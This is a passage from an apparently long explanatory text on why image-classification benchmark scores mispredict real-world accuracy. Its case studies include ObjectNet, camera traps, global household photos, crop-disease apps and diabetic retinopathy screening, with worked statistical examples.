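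ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between orientations and 15 between viewpoints. Barbu and colleagues conclude that these factors explain much of the loss in accuracy, because accuracy in the best settings came close to the ImageNet level. But they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, so a setting could rank first by luck. Each class has only about 40 photographs per room. If the network classified 29% of them correctly in every room, on average, chance alone would put its best room about 15 points above its worst. The room's real effect may therefore be much smaller than the published 15 points.

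Training on ObjectNet photographs helped only moderately. When the team retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight photographs per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 per class it reached 50%. On the datasets that Kornblith and colleagues studied, eight images per class typically added about 37 points. Retraining more than the last layer might have helped more.

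Random poses also don't reproduce anyone's actual use, since few people keep their chairs upside down in the washroom. Let *A*ᵢ be a model's accuracy in condition *i* and *w*ᵢ the share of pictures in that condition. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = \sum_i w_i A_i$$

Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of upright objects and 30% of turned ones. If a tenth of the test pictures show upright objects, it scores 34%. In a home where nine tenths of the objects are upright, the same model would be right 66% of the time. ObjectNet records the requested room, orientation and viewpoint of every picture, so a user who knew how common each one was in their own setting could reweight the results to match.

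The correction works only for conditions that someone thought to record. ObjectNet contains only movable indoor objects that are neither very large nor dangerous. Most are centred in the picture, and few are partly hidden. The designers left clutter, lighting and hidden objects for later versions. Objects in some classes also still tend to be particular colours.

### Cropping to the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet tests both locating the labelled object and recognizing it. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object, while ObjectNet's often show several, so a network can be marked wrong for naming the table when the label is the teapot on it. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs of classes shared with ImageNet, then tested networks on only the contents of the boxes.

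Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results on whole photographs. The second comparison is fairer because the same code produced both scores. Accuracy on bananas, for instance, rose from 27% to 70%. But even adding 25 points to the best published result would not close the gap with ImageNet. Borji also found many photographs that people struggle to recognise, and models tended to get these wrong.

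Which score is relevant depends on the use. Someone who fills a phone's screen with a teapot has already cropped the picture, whereas a household robot has to find the teapot first. The choice between cropped and full pictures mattered less for comparing models. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of networks trained on very large datasets, reports higher scores on Borji's cropped pictures but the same trend from model to model.

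Most of the 2019 gap later disappeared, at least for some models. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) lists a CLIP model with 72.3% on ObjectNet and 76.2% on ImageNet. The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 classes. CLIP learned from captioned web images and has no special mechanism for handling viewpoint, rotation or background, although Barbu and colleagues had suggested that the next large gain might come from network designs that deal directly with these.

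### The same animals at new locations

Fang and colleagues took their camera-trap dataset from an earlier project designed to test performance at new locations. A camera trap stays in one place and takes a picture when something warm or moving passes. Nobody frames the shot. The background hardly changes, so a network can learn it along with the animals.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras, all in the American Southwest and all recording the same kinds of animal. They trained networks on pictures from ten cameras, used one more for validation, and tested on the original ten and the remaining nine. The table gives the share of animals that the network misidentified.

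| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole photographs, best frame of a burst | 14.9% | 28.7% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Animal cropped out, best frame of a burst | 5.5% | 12.1% |

A camera takes up to five pictures in a burst, and the "best frame" rows count a burst as correct if the network got any of them right. Cropping, which had also helped on ObjectNet, more than halved the error at both sets of cameras, but the error at the new cameras was still more than twice as high as at the others. Both sets had a similar overall mix of species, so the mix probably doesn't explain the difference.

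Even the score at familiar cameras was a little higher than a park service could expect in use, because a park service applies its model to the next season. Beery and colleagues drew the training pictures from even days and the test pictures from odd days, so both sets covered the same seasons. They alternated days to isolate the effect of location, having found that splitting at a single date made the test harder because vegetation and animals change with the seasons.

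Camera trap classifiers can lose more accuracy in a new region than on a new camera. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) write in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically in a new region because the backgrounds change and unfamiliar species appear. They propose finding the animals with a general animal detector, then training a classifier on a small set of local labels.

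### Holding out whole cameras and hospitals

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to ten datasets, which they adapted with help from specialists in each field. The camera-trap dataset, iWildCam, which Miller and colleagues later used, has 203,029 photographs and covers 182 species. The training set contains no photographs from the 48 test cameras or the 32 validation cameras. A further test set has 8,154 photographs from the training cameras.

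A standard network had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on images from the cameras used in training and 31.0 on images from new cameras. On the tissue samples in Camelyon17, accuracy fell from 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals to 70.3% on patches from a new one.

Such a drop can have two causes, because the new pictures may be unlike the training pictures or may simply be harder. Write *A*(*P* → *Q*) for the score of a model trained on source *P* and tested on source *Q*. The drop then splits into two parts:

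$$A(P \to P) - A(P \to Q) = [A(P \to P) - A(Q \to Q)] + [A(Q \to Q) - A(P \to Q)]$$

The first part is the difference in difficulty, and only the second is due to training on the wrong source. Measuring them separately requires a full training set from *Q*, which researchers rarely have. As a substitute, Koh and colleagues sometimes mixed pictures from *Q* into the training data. On the satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with this mixture and 32.3% without it, so the difficulty of the test images does not fully explain the lower figure. For iWildCam, they relied on the random assignment of cameras, which should make the two groups about equally difficult.

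These drops are probably larger than usual. Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which the shift substantially reduced performance and left out others in which it did not, including one on recognising objects in street scenes from different locations.

A test can also contain many photographs but cover few places. Suppose accuracy varies between cameras with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over *m* cameras then has a standard error of about 20/√*m* points, which is 2.9 for iWildCam's 48 test cameras and 6.7 for the nine new cameras in Beery and colleagues' study. Treating iWildCam's 42,791 test photographs as independent would give a standard error of only about 0.2 points. Accuracy at a particular camera can also be far from the average. If the variation follows a normal curve, about a third of cameras would be more than 20 points above or below it.

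### Photographs from homes in 54 countries

Web photographs come disproportionately from Europe and North America. Two datasets meant to correct this contain photographs that people around the world took and labeled in their own homes. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries. GeoDE (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) has 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object from six world regions.

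The final version of *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024) tests 98 models on both datasets and on several variants of ImageNet. For each test set, it fits a line relating the models' scores to their ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Points gained per ImageNet point | *R²* |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |
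| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 1.50 | 0.74 |

Richards and colleagues report that progress on standard benchmarks was 2.5 times as fast as on global data. The last three rows average 1.44 points per ImageNet point, which is 2.7 times DollarStreet's 0.53. The paper's abstract describes the ratio as a comparison with ImageNet, but that ratio would be 1.9, because ImageNet gains one point per ImageNet point by definition. The choice of comparison matters because the early models did very badly on sketches and renditions, which left them more room to improve.

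The high *R²* for DollarStreet means that ImageNet accuracy still predicted well which models would do better there, though it was a poor guide to their actual scores. One vision transformer classified only 23.5% of the DollarStreet pictures correctly. When the researchers retrained just its last layer on other DollarStreet pictures, accuracy rose to 76.8%, so the rest of the network must already have been extracting useful information from these photographs. Part of the original failure may have come from translating ImageNet's class names into DollarStreet's, a problem that has little to do with geography.

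The gap between regions also grew on DollarStreet. The weakest models were 5.4 points more accurate on European pictures than on African ones, and the best models were 19.1 points more accurate. Accuracy rose for both regions as models improved, but almost twice as fast for Europe. GeoDE showed no such trend. Its gap averaged 5.0 points for ResNets and was 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and accuracy rose at similar rates across regions.

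Some of the widening on DollarStreet may come from measuring the gap in percentage points. A model that gets almost everything wrong can't have a large gap between regions. Suppose a weak model scores 12% in Europe and 7% in Africa. If a better model scores 50% in Europe and the gap stays the same on the probit scale, it will score 38% in Africa, and the gap in percentage points will grow from 5 to 12. "More than tripled" may therefore overstate how much the disparity grew, though the model is still less accurate for users in Africa.

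Retraining on local pictures reduced the gap, while larger models and more training data did not. The gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on DollarStreet and from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE, which the researchers had not used for retraining.

### Hard pictures, old pictures and feedback

ImageNet's makers kept pictures whose labels people agreed on, and the rebuilt test set showed how strongly this choice affects accuracy. A test set is closer to real use if its labels come from a source other than the picture. ObjectNet's workers knew what they were photographing, and the team told its checkers to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules. Biologists label a blurred animal by looking at clearer frames from the same burst. People who photograph their own homes know what the objects are. With all three methods, a test set can include pictures that a stranger would find ambiguous,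 but it also includes some that nobody could recognise.

Later processing can remove the hard pictures again. *WildIng* (2026), a study of wildlife models in new regions, uses a version of a large Serengeti dataset limited to single animals that a detector found with a confidence above 0.7. Such a test might leave out an animal half hidden in the grass, which the park service would still have to identify.

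*WildIng* also tests its models on Beery and colleagues' photographs, which were at least eight years old by then. Reusing old photographs makes results comparable across years, but it leaves out pictures taken with newer cameras and species that have since moved into the area. A published test set can also end up in the web data used to train later models. Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet picture so that others could find copies, but model developers still have to look for them.

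Using a model can change the pictures it has to classify. Rangers may move their cameras to places where the model has reported rare animals. People who use a phone app may learn to hold objects in ways that get an answer. A test set collected before the model's release cannot include these changes.

Feedback from a model can also distort a later test set by influencing which images people label. Suppose a wildlife model assigns high confidence to 80% of its photographs and classifies 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If staff check only the low-confidence photographs and later use them as a test set, they will measure 60%. To estimate overall accuracy, they need to label a random sample as well.

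### Whether a test can predict performance

In a 2023 blog post, Recht concluded from the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets that benchmarks are remarkably good at ranking models but cannot be used to predict how a model will perform on new data. Recht also distinguished adaptive overfitting from statistical overfitting, which is the chance error of a finite test set, and from contextual overfitting, which occurs when the new data differ from the data used to build the model.

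Results on ObjectNet and DollarStreet mostly support Recht's finding on ranking. ImageNet accuracy explains 90% and 93% of the variation in scores on them, respectively, but the 98 models differ so much in quality that these figures are weak evidence about the order of the best few. Camera traps provide weaker support, since models trained without ImageNet followed the trend only loosely.

The doubled error at new cameras looks like contextual overfitting. Test-set reuse is an unlikely cause, because Beery and colleagues had only just built the dataset. But whether the overfitting is contextual or statistical depends on what counts as one observation. A new camera is a change of context if each photograph is an observation, but if each camera is one, a new camera is another draw from the same population, and the loss comes from having trained on only ten. Koh and colleagues included more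 than 200 training cameras so that a model could learn from the variation between them.

Recht's second conclusion is too strong if it covers every possible test set. Each month, a wildlife agency could label a random sample of new photographs from its own cameras, test its model on them, and then add them to the training data. Many companies maintain their test sets in roughly this way. If conditions change slowly, the latest score should forecast next month's accuracy well, because the assumptions of the holdout method nearly hold. At 80% accuracy, about 680 independent photographs would give a margin of error of three percentage points, but a burst of five pictures of the same coyote counts as little more than one independent photograph.

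Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) lend this view some support in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They observe that traditional machine learning systems have often worked on data unlike their training data "with only modest harm", though they exclude generative models, whose earlier outputs influence later ones.

The camera-trap results show why a test set has to match deployment closely. For someone installing cameras at new sites in the Southwest, the test at familiar cameras would have understated the error by 22 points. The test at nine other sites would have been a much better, though imprecise, guide.

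Regularly replacing a test set does not fix a mismatch between its images and the intended use. Barbu and colleagues automated their data collection so that they could replace ObjectNet regularly, which would help against overfitting. But a new ObjectNet would still show objects in random poses, and its score would not predict accuracy in an ordinary kitchen. A new DollarStreet would have a similar problem for a user in one country, because its average mixes regions where the same model performs very differently.

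None of these projects tracked a deployed model's score from month to month, so they don't directly test how well a score predicts later performance. The closest evidence is mixed. Koh and colleagues found that a validation set from held-out sources generally gave a good estimate of performance on the test sources. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie and colleagues (2021) found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam. Differences between individual cameras may be part of the reason, since the two sets contain only 32 and 48 cameras.

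### Tracking research and certifying a product

In *Compass and certificate*, an essay for Stanford's AIMS lab, Koyejo argues that the two sides of such disputes have different uses of a score in mind. Researchers use it as a compass to see whether a change improves a model, so it only has to rank models correctly. A buyer or regulator needs a certificate that the model is good enough, so the score itself has to reflect how well the model performs where people will use it. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a model beats an alternative from whether it is good enough.

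A researcher who follows a misleading score wastes some time and computing power, but a wrong certificate mostly harms people who had no part in the testing. A company can protect itself by running a pilot before it commits. Koyejo points out that regulators often can't do this and must either rely on evidence from before the release or act after something has gone wrong.

The two uses also require handling the test set differently. WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data but kept the labelled data and metrics the same, so that earlier results stayed comparable. That suits researchers tracking progress, but not an agency that needs to know how accurate its model is this year. The agency refreshes its test set, so its scores of 81% last spring and 84% this month come from different photographs. To find out whether the new model is better, it has to run both models on the same photographs.

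Koyejo warns that even a ranking needs evidence that it will hold under the changes that matter. Results on DollarStreet show that the ranking also depends on which quantity researchers track. The newer models had higher average accuracy and were more accurate in both Europe and Africa, but they had a larger accuracy gap between the two regions.

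## Crop disease recognition in the field

A farmer who sprays a field on the advice of a phone app needs to know how often the app is right, not just whether it beats another app. Accuracy on PlantVillage, the best-known benchmark for plant diseases, is a very misleading guide to this. The dataset contains about 54,000 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes, each pairing one of 14 crops with a disease or with "healthy". In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet on it, and their best network classified 99.35% of the held-out images correctly. They also tested on two small sets of photographs from web searches and agricultural advice services, where the best scores were 31.4% and 31.7%.

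Random guessing would score 2.6%, so some of what the networks learned did carry over to these photographs. Each set has only about 120 images, which gives a margin of error of eight points. Mohanty and colleagues reported the best network's accuracy on each set, so a network chosen without looking at these photographs would probably do worse. Growers usually know what crop they have planted. When the team supplied that information, accuracy on one set was 47.8%, against 22.5% for guessing. The preprint's abstract includes both the 31.4% and the 99.35%, but the journal abstract includes only the higher figure.

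### Eight background pixels

Memorising individual photographs does not explain the drop. For 41,112 of the images, Mohanty and colleagues knew which ones showed the same leaf, and they kept photographs of the same leaf together when splitting the data into training and test sets. A GoogLeNet trained on a fifth of the images scored 98.2% on the rest. The researchers took this as evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't rule out a misleading cue present throughout the collection.

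PlantVillage's makers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black background and photographed them outdoors with a single camera, in sun or under cloud. If they photographed one disease on a dull morning and another on a bright afternoon, the light alone could reveal the label. Noyan (2022) tested this in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* by reducing every photograph to eight background pixels, taken from the corners and the middles of the sides. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the class from these pixels with 49.0% accuracy. Always guessing the largest class would score about 10%. On MNIST digits, the same method scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

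Noyan split the images at random, so some of the 49% may come from photographs of the same leaf appearing in both the training and test sets. A random split also puts the same light and background colours in both sets, so a network that relies on them loses no accuracy on the test. The 99% is a fair estimate of accuracy on more photographs from the same sessions.

The eight-pixel result shows that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show that the networks used it. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds, GoogLeNet still scored 99.25%. The network that scored 31.4% on web photographs was also trained without backgrounds, so it can't have failed because it had learned to link background colour with disease. Noyan replies that lighting and focus affect how the leaf looks as well. This is plausible, but Noyan's experiment is weak evidence for it, because a random forest given only a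 measure of each leaf's blur scored 10.0%, no better than always naming the largest class.

Later work examines which parts of the image the networks use. *TinyCNN* (2026) found that when a PlantVillage model failed on other photographs, the regions that most influenced its answers had shifted from the leaf to the background. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) proposes testing each model on the original image, the leaf alone and the background alone. A model that does well on the background alone has learned to use cues other than the leaf.

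### Whether more varied data is enough

Mohanty and colleagues expected that a larger and more varied set of training images would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. Noyan warned that adding images carelessly can create new shortcuts. In one extended version of PlantVillage, 28 of the 58 classes had only laboratory images and 18 had only field images, so a network could rule out many classes by recognising the setting.

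In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026), Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues trained networks on PlantVillage, on PlantDoc, and on a pool of six datasets from the United States, India and Africa. PlantDoc contains about 2,600 web photographs, most with natural backgrounds. The table gives the macro F1 score for naming the disease, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training images | Score on PlantVillage | Score on PlantDoc |
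|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99.1 | 12.9 |
| PlantDoc | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| All six datasets | 98.9 | 39.6 |

A network trained on PlantDoc itself reaches only 58.1, so about 41 of the 86 points lost in the drop from 99.1 to 12.9 reflect harder photographs and a much smaller training set. The other 45 come from training on a different dataset.

Nalwanga and colleagues present the rise from 12.9 to 39.6 as a benefit of varied data, but the pool included PlantDoc's own training images, so this was not a test on an unfamiliar source. A network trained only on PlantDoc's images, which matched the test images, scored more than 18 points higher than the one trained on all six datasets, a pool about 65 times as large. The pooled network had more crops and diseases to choose from, which may explain part of the gap.

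PlantDoc also represents field conditions imperfectly. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) notes that the dataset includes some laboratory photographs and many images with watermarks.

### A cassava app in Tanzania

Hughes, who helped create PlantVillage, also helped build a smartphone model that detects problems in cassava, a staple crop in much of Africa. The model draws boxes around leaflets and labels the problem. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* describes the Android app that uses it. The training photographs came from experimental fields in Tanzania, so they showed plants growing outdoors.

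For the field test in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues, 2019), an expert chose 120 leaves with mosaic disease, brown streak disease or mite damage, half with pronounced symptoms and half with mild ones. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of affected leaflets found.

| Images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
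|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set, pronounced symptoms | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.79 |
| Field photographs, pronounced symptoms | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 |
| Field photographs, mild symptoms | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 |

When the model marked a leaflet as having a pronounced symptom, it was nearly as reliable as before, but it missed most of the affected leaflets. It found only 4.4% of those with mild mosaic disease. A farmer could reasonably act on a box that appears on the screen, but should not assume that a plant without one is healthy. The model showed a box only when its confidence was at least 85%. A lower threshold would find more diseased leaflets but also produce more false alarms.

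The test differed from training in several ways, including the use of a phone camera. The training images showed only pronounced symptoms, which probably explains much of the failure on mild ones. Recall in a real field therefore depends on how far the disease has advanced. If nine tenths of the affected leaflets had mild symptoms, the model would find about 19% of all affected leaflets. The test conditions were also easier than ordinary use, since the team wiped the leaves clean and held an umbrella over them in bright sun.

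### Grape datasets that share photographs

Testing a model on a second dataset is a good check only if that dataset's images were not in the training set. Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, searched public grape leaf datasets for identical images. They also trained a vision transformer on PlantVillage's 4,062 grape photographs and tested it on other datasets with the same four classes.

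| Test dataset | Images identical to PlantVillage's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage, held-out images | – | 99.8% |
| New Plant Diseases | 4,062 | 100% |
| Grape Leaf Disease Dataset | 1,598 | 100% |
| PDR2018 | 89 | 99.8% |
| GVLiD, photographed in vineyards | None found | 16.7% |

The next three datasets all share images with PlantVillage, so although they seem to confirm the PlantVillage model's performance, they are not fully independent tests. New Plant Diseases contains every PlantVillage grape photograph, and the Grape Leaf Disease Dataset consists entirely of PlantVillage images. A search for exact copies found only 89 in PDR2018, but this kind of search misses copies that have been resized or compressed again.

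On the vineyard images, the model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The vineyard photographs can be classified, since a model of the same design trained on GVLiD scored 89.7% on held-out images from that dataset. That model scored 29.0% on PlantVillage. Canoski and colleagues trained each model only once, but variation between runs is very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

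Two datasets that cover the same diseases don't necessarily pose the same task either. Canoski and colleagues trained a detector to draw boxes around two kinds of mildew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.755 on its own dataset and 0.0016 on another with the same two diseases. The two datasets had different rules for drawing the boxes.

PlantVillage's grape images are also of little use for ranking models, because six of the ten architectures that Canoski and colleagues compared scored 100% on them. All ten scored 100% on New Plant Diseases. The team retrained the ten separately on two vineyard datasets, GVLiD and one from Portugal, and the two rankings had a Spearman coefficient of about 0.66. The datasets have different classes, and some of the disagreement is chance, because all ten models scored within about three points of each other on GVLiD.

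### Scores on field images in 2026

Models can now do well on field photographs if their training images came from the same place. The best accuracy in Canoski and colleagues' study was 90% on GVLiD and 98% on the Portuguese dataset, where most photographs show a single, fully visible leaf. Both test sets were random splits of the same datasets used for training, so accuracy in another vineyard could be much lower.

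*Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 63.9% on PlantDoc's 27 classes, rising to 68.5% when a multimodal model, Gemma 4, was also given the image and weighed the answers of two image classifiers. With 252 test images, the margin of error on each score is about six points. On tomato photographs taken by a field robot, the classifiers alone scored between 96.8% and 99.8%. But these photographs covered only three diseases, and all the late blight images came from one field while the images of the other two diseases came from another. A classifier could therefore have recognised late blight partly by the field, the same problem as with PlantVillage.

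A test on a separate dataset is more informative. In *BananaVLM*, Jena and Arjunan (2026) fine-tuned a multimodal model to recognise eight banana problems and healthy plants. It scored 92.2% on held-out images and 83.3% on 743 photographs from an independent dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025 without this fine-tuning, scored about 42% and 20%.

General models improve when given reference material. In *SAGE* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet identified corn diseases from a list of 30. It was right 42% of the time from the photograph alone, and 60% when it could also consult symptom descriptions and up to eight labelled photographs. On tomatoes, with 20 diseases, it reached 76% with the same help. Each crop had 88 test images, so the margins of error are around ten points. The image collection also includes PlantVillage, so the scores don't reflect field photographs alone.

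### Four hundred field images against ten thousand clean ones

Noyan recommends collecting a separate dataset that matches the intended use and reporting accuracy on it. Such a dataset will usually be small and have some wrong labels, but it can still predict performance in that use much better than a large, clean benchmark.

Suppose an app that classifies leaves only as diseased or healthy scores 95% on 10,000 clean images, with a standard error of 0.2 points, but its true accuracy in the field is 80%. The benchmark score is precise, but it overestimates field accuracy by 15 points. Testing on more clean images would not close that gap.

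The developers now photograph 400 leaves in the field, and a technician labels them, getting 10% wrong at random. By the earlier formula for noisy two-class labels, the expected reading is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Since the developers know the error rate, they can correct for it:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{0.74 - 0.10}{1 - 2 \times 0.10} = 0.80$$

The correction also magnifies the sampling error, giving a standard error of

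$$\frac{1}{0.8}\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{400}} \approx 0.027$$

or about 2.7 points. The 95% margin is a little over five points either way, which is wide but easily excludes 95%. Even the uncorrected 74% is much closer to the truth than the benchmark score. A corrected sample of just 14 field images would have a standard error of about 15 points, as large as the benchmark's error.

If the app's field accuracy were 94%, the clean set would give the closer estimate, off by only one point. But the developers can't know the field accuracy without field images.

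This calculation assumes that the 400 photographs are a fair sample of the leaves the app will meet. Farmers who send in pictures may favour striking symptoms, which would make the app look better than it is. Photographs from the same farm also tend to resemble each other. If *m* photographs come from each farm and their results have a correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

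With 20 photographs from each of 20 farms and *r* = 0.1, the standard error rises from 2.7 to 4.7 points.

The developers also need to know the label error rate. If the technician gets 15% of the labels wrong but the developers correct for 10%, they will estimate the model's accuracy at 76% instead of 80%. Laboratory tests on some of the leaves would give a better estimate of the error rate. Ramcharan and colleagues suggest genetic tests for mild cassava infections, because even researchers struggle to tell mild mosaic disease from mild brown streak.

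Labeling mistakes that are not random can distort the result more. Suppose the technician and the app overlook the same faint symptoms, so that the app also gets every mislabeled image wrong. The measured accuracy would be 90%, and the correction would raise it to 100%.

### Choosing between two apps

A small field sample is much less useful for choosing between similar models. Suppose one app is a point more accurate than another in the field, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of images. With *n* correctly labelled images, the standard error of the difference is about

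$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}}$$

With 400 field images, the standard error of one app's one-point lead over another is 1.6 points, more than the lead itself. About 4,000 images are needed for the lead to equal two standard errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the expected lead shrinks to 0.8 points and the number of images needed rises to about 6,250. With 400 images and that error rate, the better app would come out ahead only about 70% of the time.

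On the 10,000 clean images, a one-point lead would be more than three standard errors. The clean benchmark is therefore better for telling which of the two apps is more accurate, provided the same app leads in the field. A one-point lead is weak evidence that it does. Among the stronger networks tested on the cassava leaf competition data, for example, scoring ten points higher on ImageNet went with a gain of only about 0.2 points. The developers can use clean images to discard models that are far behind, but they still need field images to measure how often the rest are right.

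## AI screening for eye disease and breast cancer

A medical screening system can miss disease or raise false alarms, so researchers report a separate figure for each kind of error. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, which is the same as recall on the cassava leaflets. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. As with the melanoma images, accuracy alone is of little use, because routine breast screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

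### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can prevent blindness, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those with signs of damage to an eye specialist.

Neural networks did very well on stored retinal photographs. Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on more than 128,000 retinal images and in 2016 reported a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93% on two separate test sets, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such a system in a setting closer to practice, using 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. But all of these photographs were gradable, meaning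 clear enough for a diagnosis.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations of and interviews with nurses who used Google's eye-screening system in 11 Thai clinics. The system's designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

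The system could also, in principle, grade patients' photographs within ten minutes, when they had been waiting up to ten weeks for a specialist to do it. But it processed the photographs on remote servers, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that only ten patients were screened in the first two hours.

Ungradable photographs can cause many unnecessary referrals even if the model's accuracy on gradable ones stays the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have serious retinopathy, and the system has a specificity of 95% on gradable photographs. If every photograph is gradable, the system refers 45 patients without serious retinopathy. If a fifth are ungradable and the clinic refers all those patients, it unnecessarily refers 180 people for that reason and another 36 because of false positives. The total is 216, almost five times as many.

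The team responded by having eye specialists review ungradable photographs together with the patient's records, instead of having the clinic refer these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

When the system could give an answer, it was usually right. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, who received the system's recommendations on the spot. A panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked each image as a precaution. Specificity was about 95% for both.

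This is good evidence that high accuracy on stored photographs can carry over to patients. It is weaker evidence about the workload, because 31.5% of the patients got a referral and the published summary combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. The study also left out people whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

### Seven systems on the same photographs

IDx-DR was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to detect retinopathy without a doctor reading the images. In a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Gulshan and colleagues' system was tested on different patients and photographs, against different reference diagnoses, so the figures don't show which system is better, although Gulshan and colleagues' look better.

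*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by running seven systems on the same photographs. The researchers invited 23 companies, and five took part on condition that their results were anonymous. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere. The 311,604 photographs came from 23,724 US veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta. The analysis included every visit, even those with unreadable photographs, for which a system was supposed to refer the patient.

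The systems' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the original grades from the veterans' health service. Because the original graders also make mistakes, experts regraded 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades. Measured against the experts' grades, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only one system did not differ significantly from the original graders on either measure, with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 81.3%. Two others had a higher sensitivity (92.7%) but a lower specificity.

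A fourth system had the highest specificity, 90.0%, but missed 25.6% of the cases at the most advanced stage, all of which the graders had caught. The published percentage and significance test imply that it missed 11 of 43. The collection had 311,604 images but few from patients at this stage, where a mistake matters most.

The paper also reports 95% intervals that are too narrow for the regraded visits. They extend about 1.4 points either way, which is only one standard error for 735 visits. The correct intervals are at least twice as wide, so the system that "matched" the graders could be several points worse than they were.

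The 35-point range in sensitivity comes from the systems themselves, not from some having easier photographs. Part of it comes from where each company set its threshold for referral, which trades missed cases against false alarms. When each company publishes results on its own photographs, a buyer can't tell whether a system is better or its test was easier. Lee and colleagues note that many earlier studies removed poor-quality images or excluded patients with other eye diseases.

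The task was also stricter than usual, because the veterans' service refers people with even the mildest retinopathy, while many health systems refer only from the moderate stage. For moderate or worse disease, three of the seven AI systems were about as sensitive as the graders. Some of the low scores therefore reflect the stricter referral threshold rather than a failure to detect disease at the usual one.

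The same system can also look better or worse depending on who comes to the clinic. The positive predictive value, the medical term for precision, is the share of referrals that are justified. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of visits that call for referral, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

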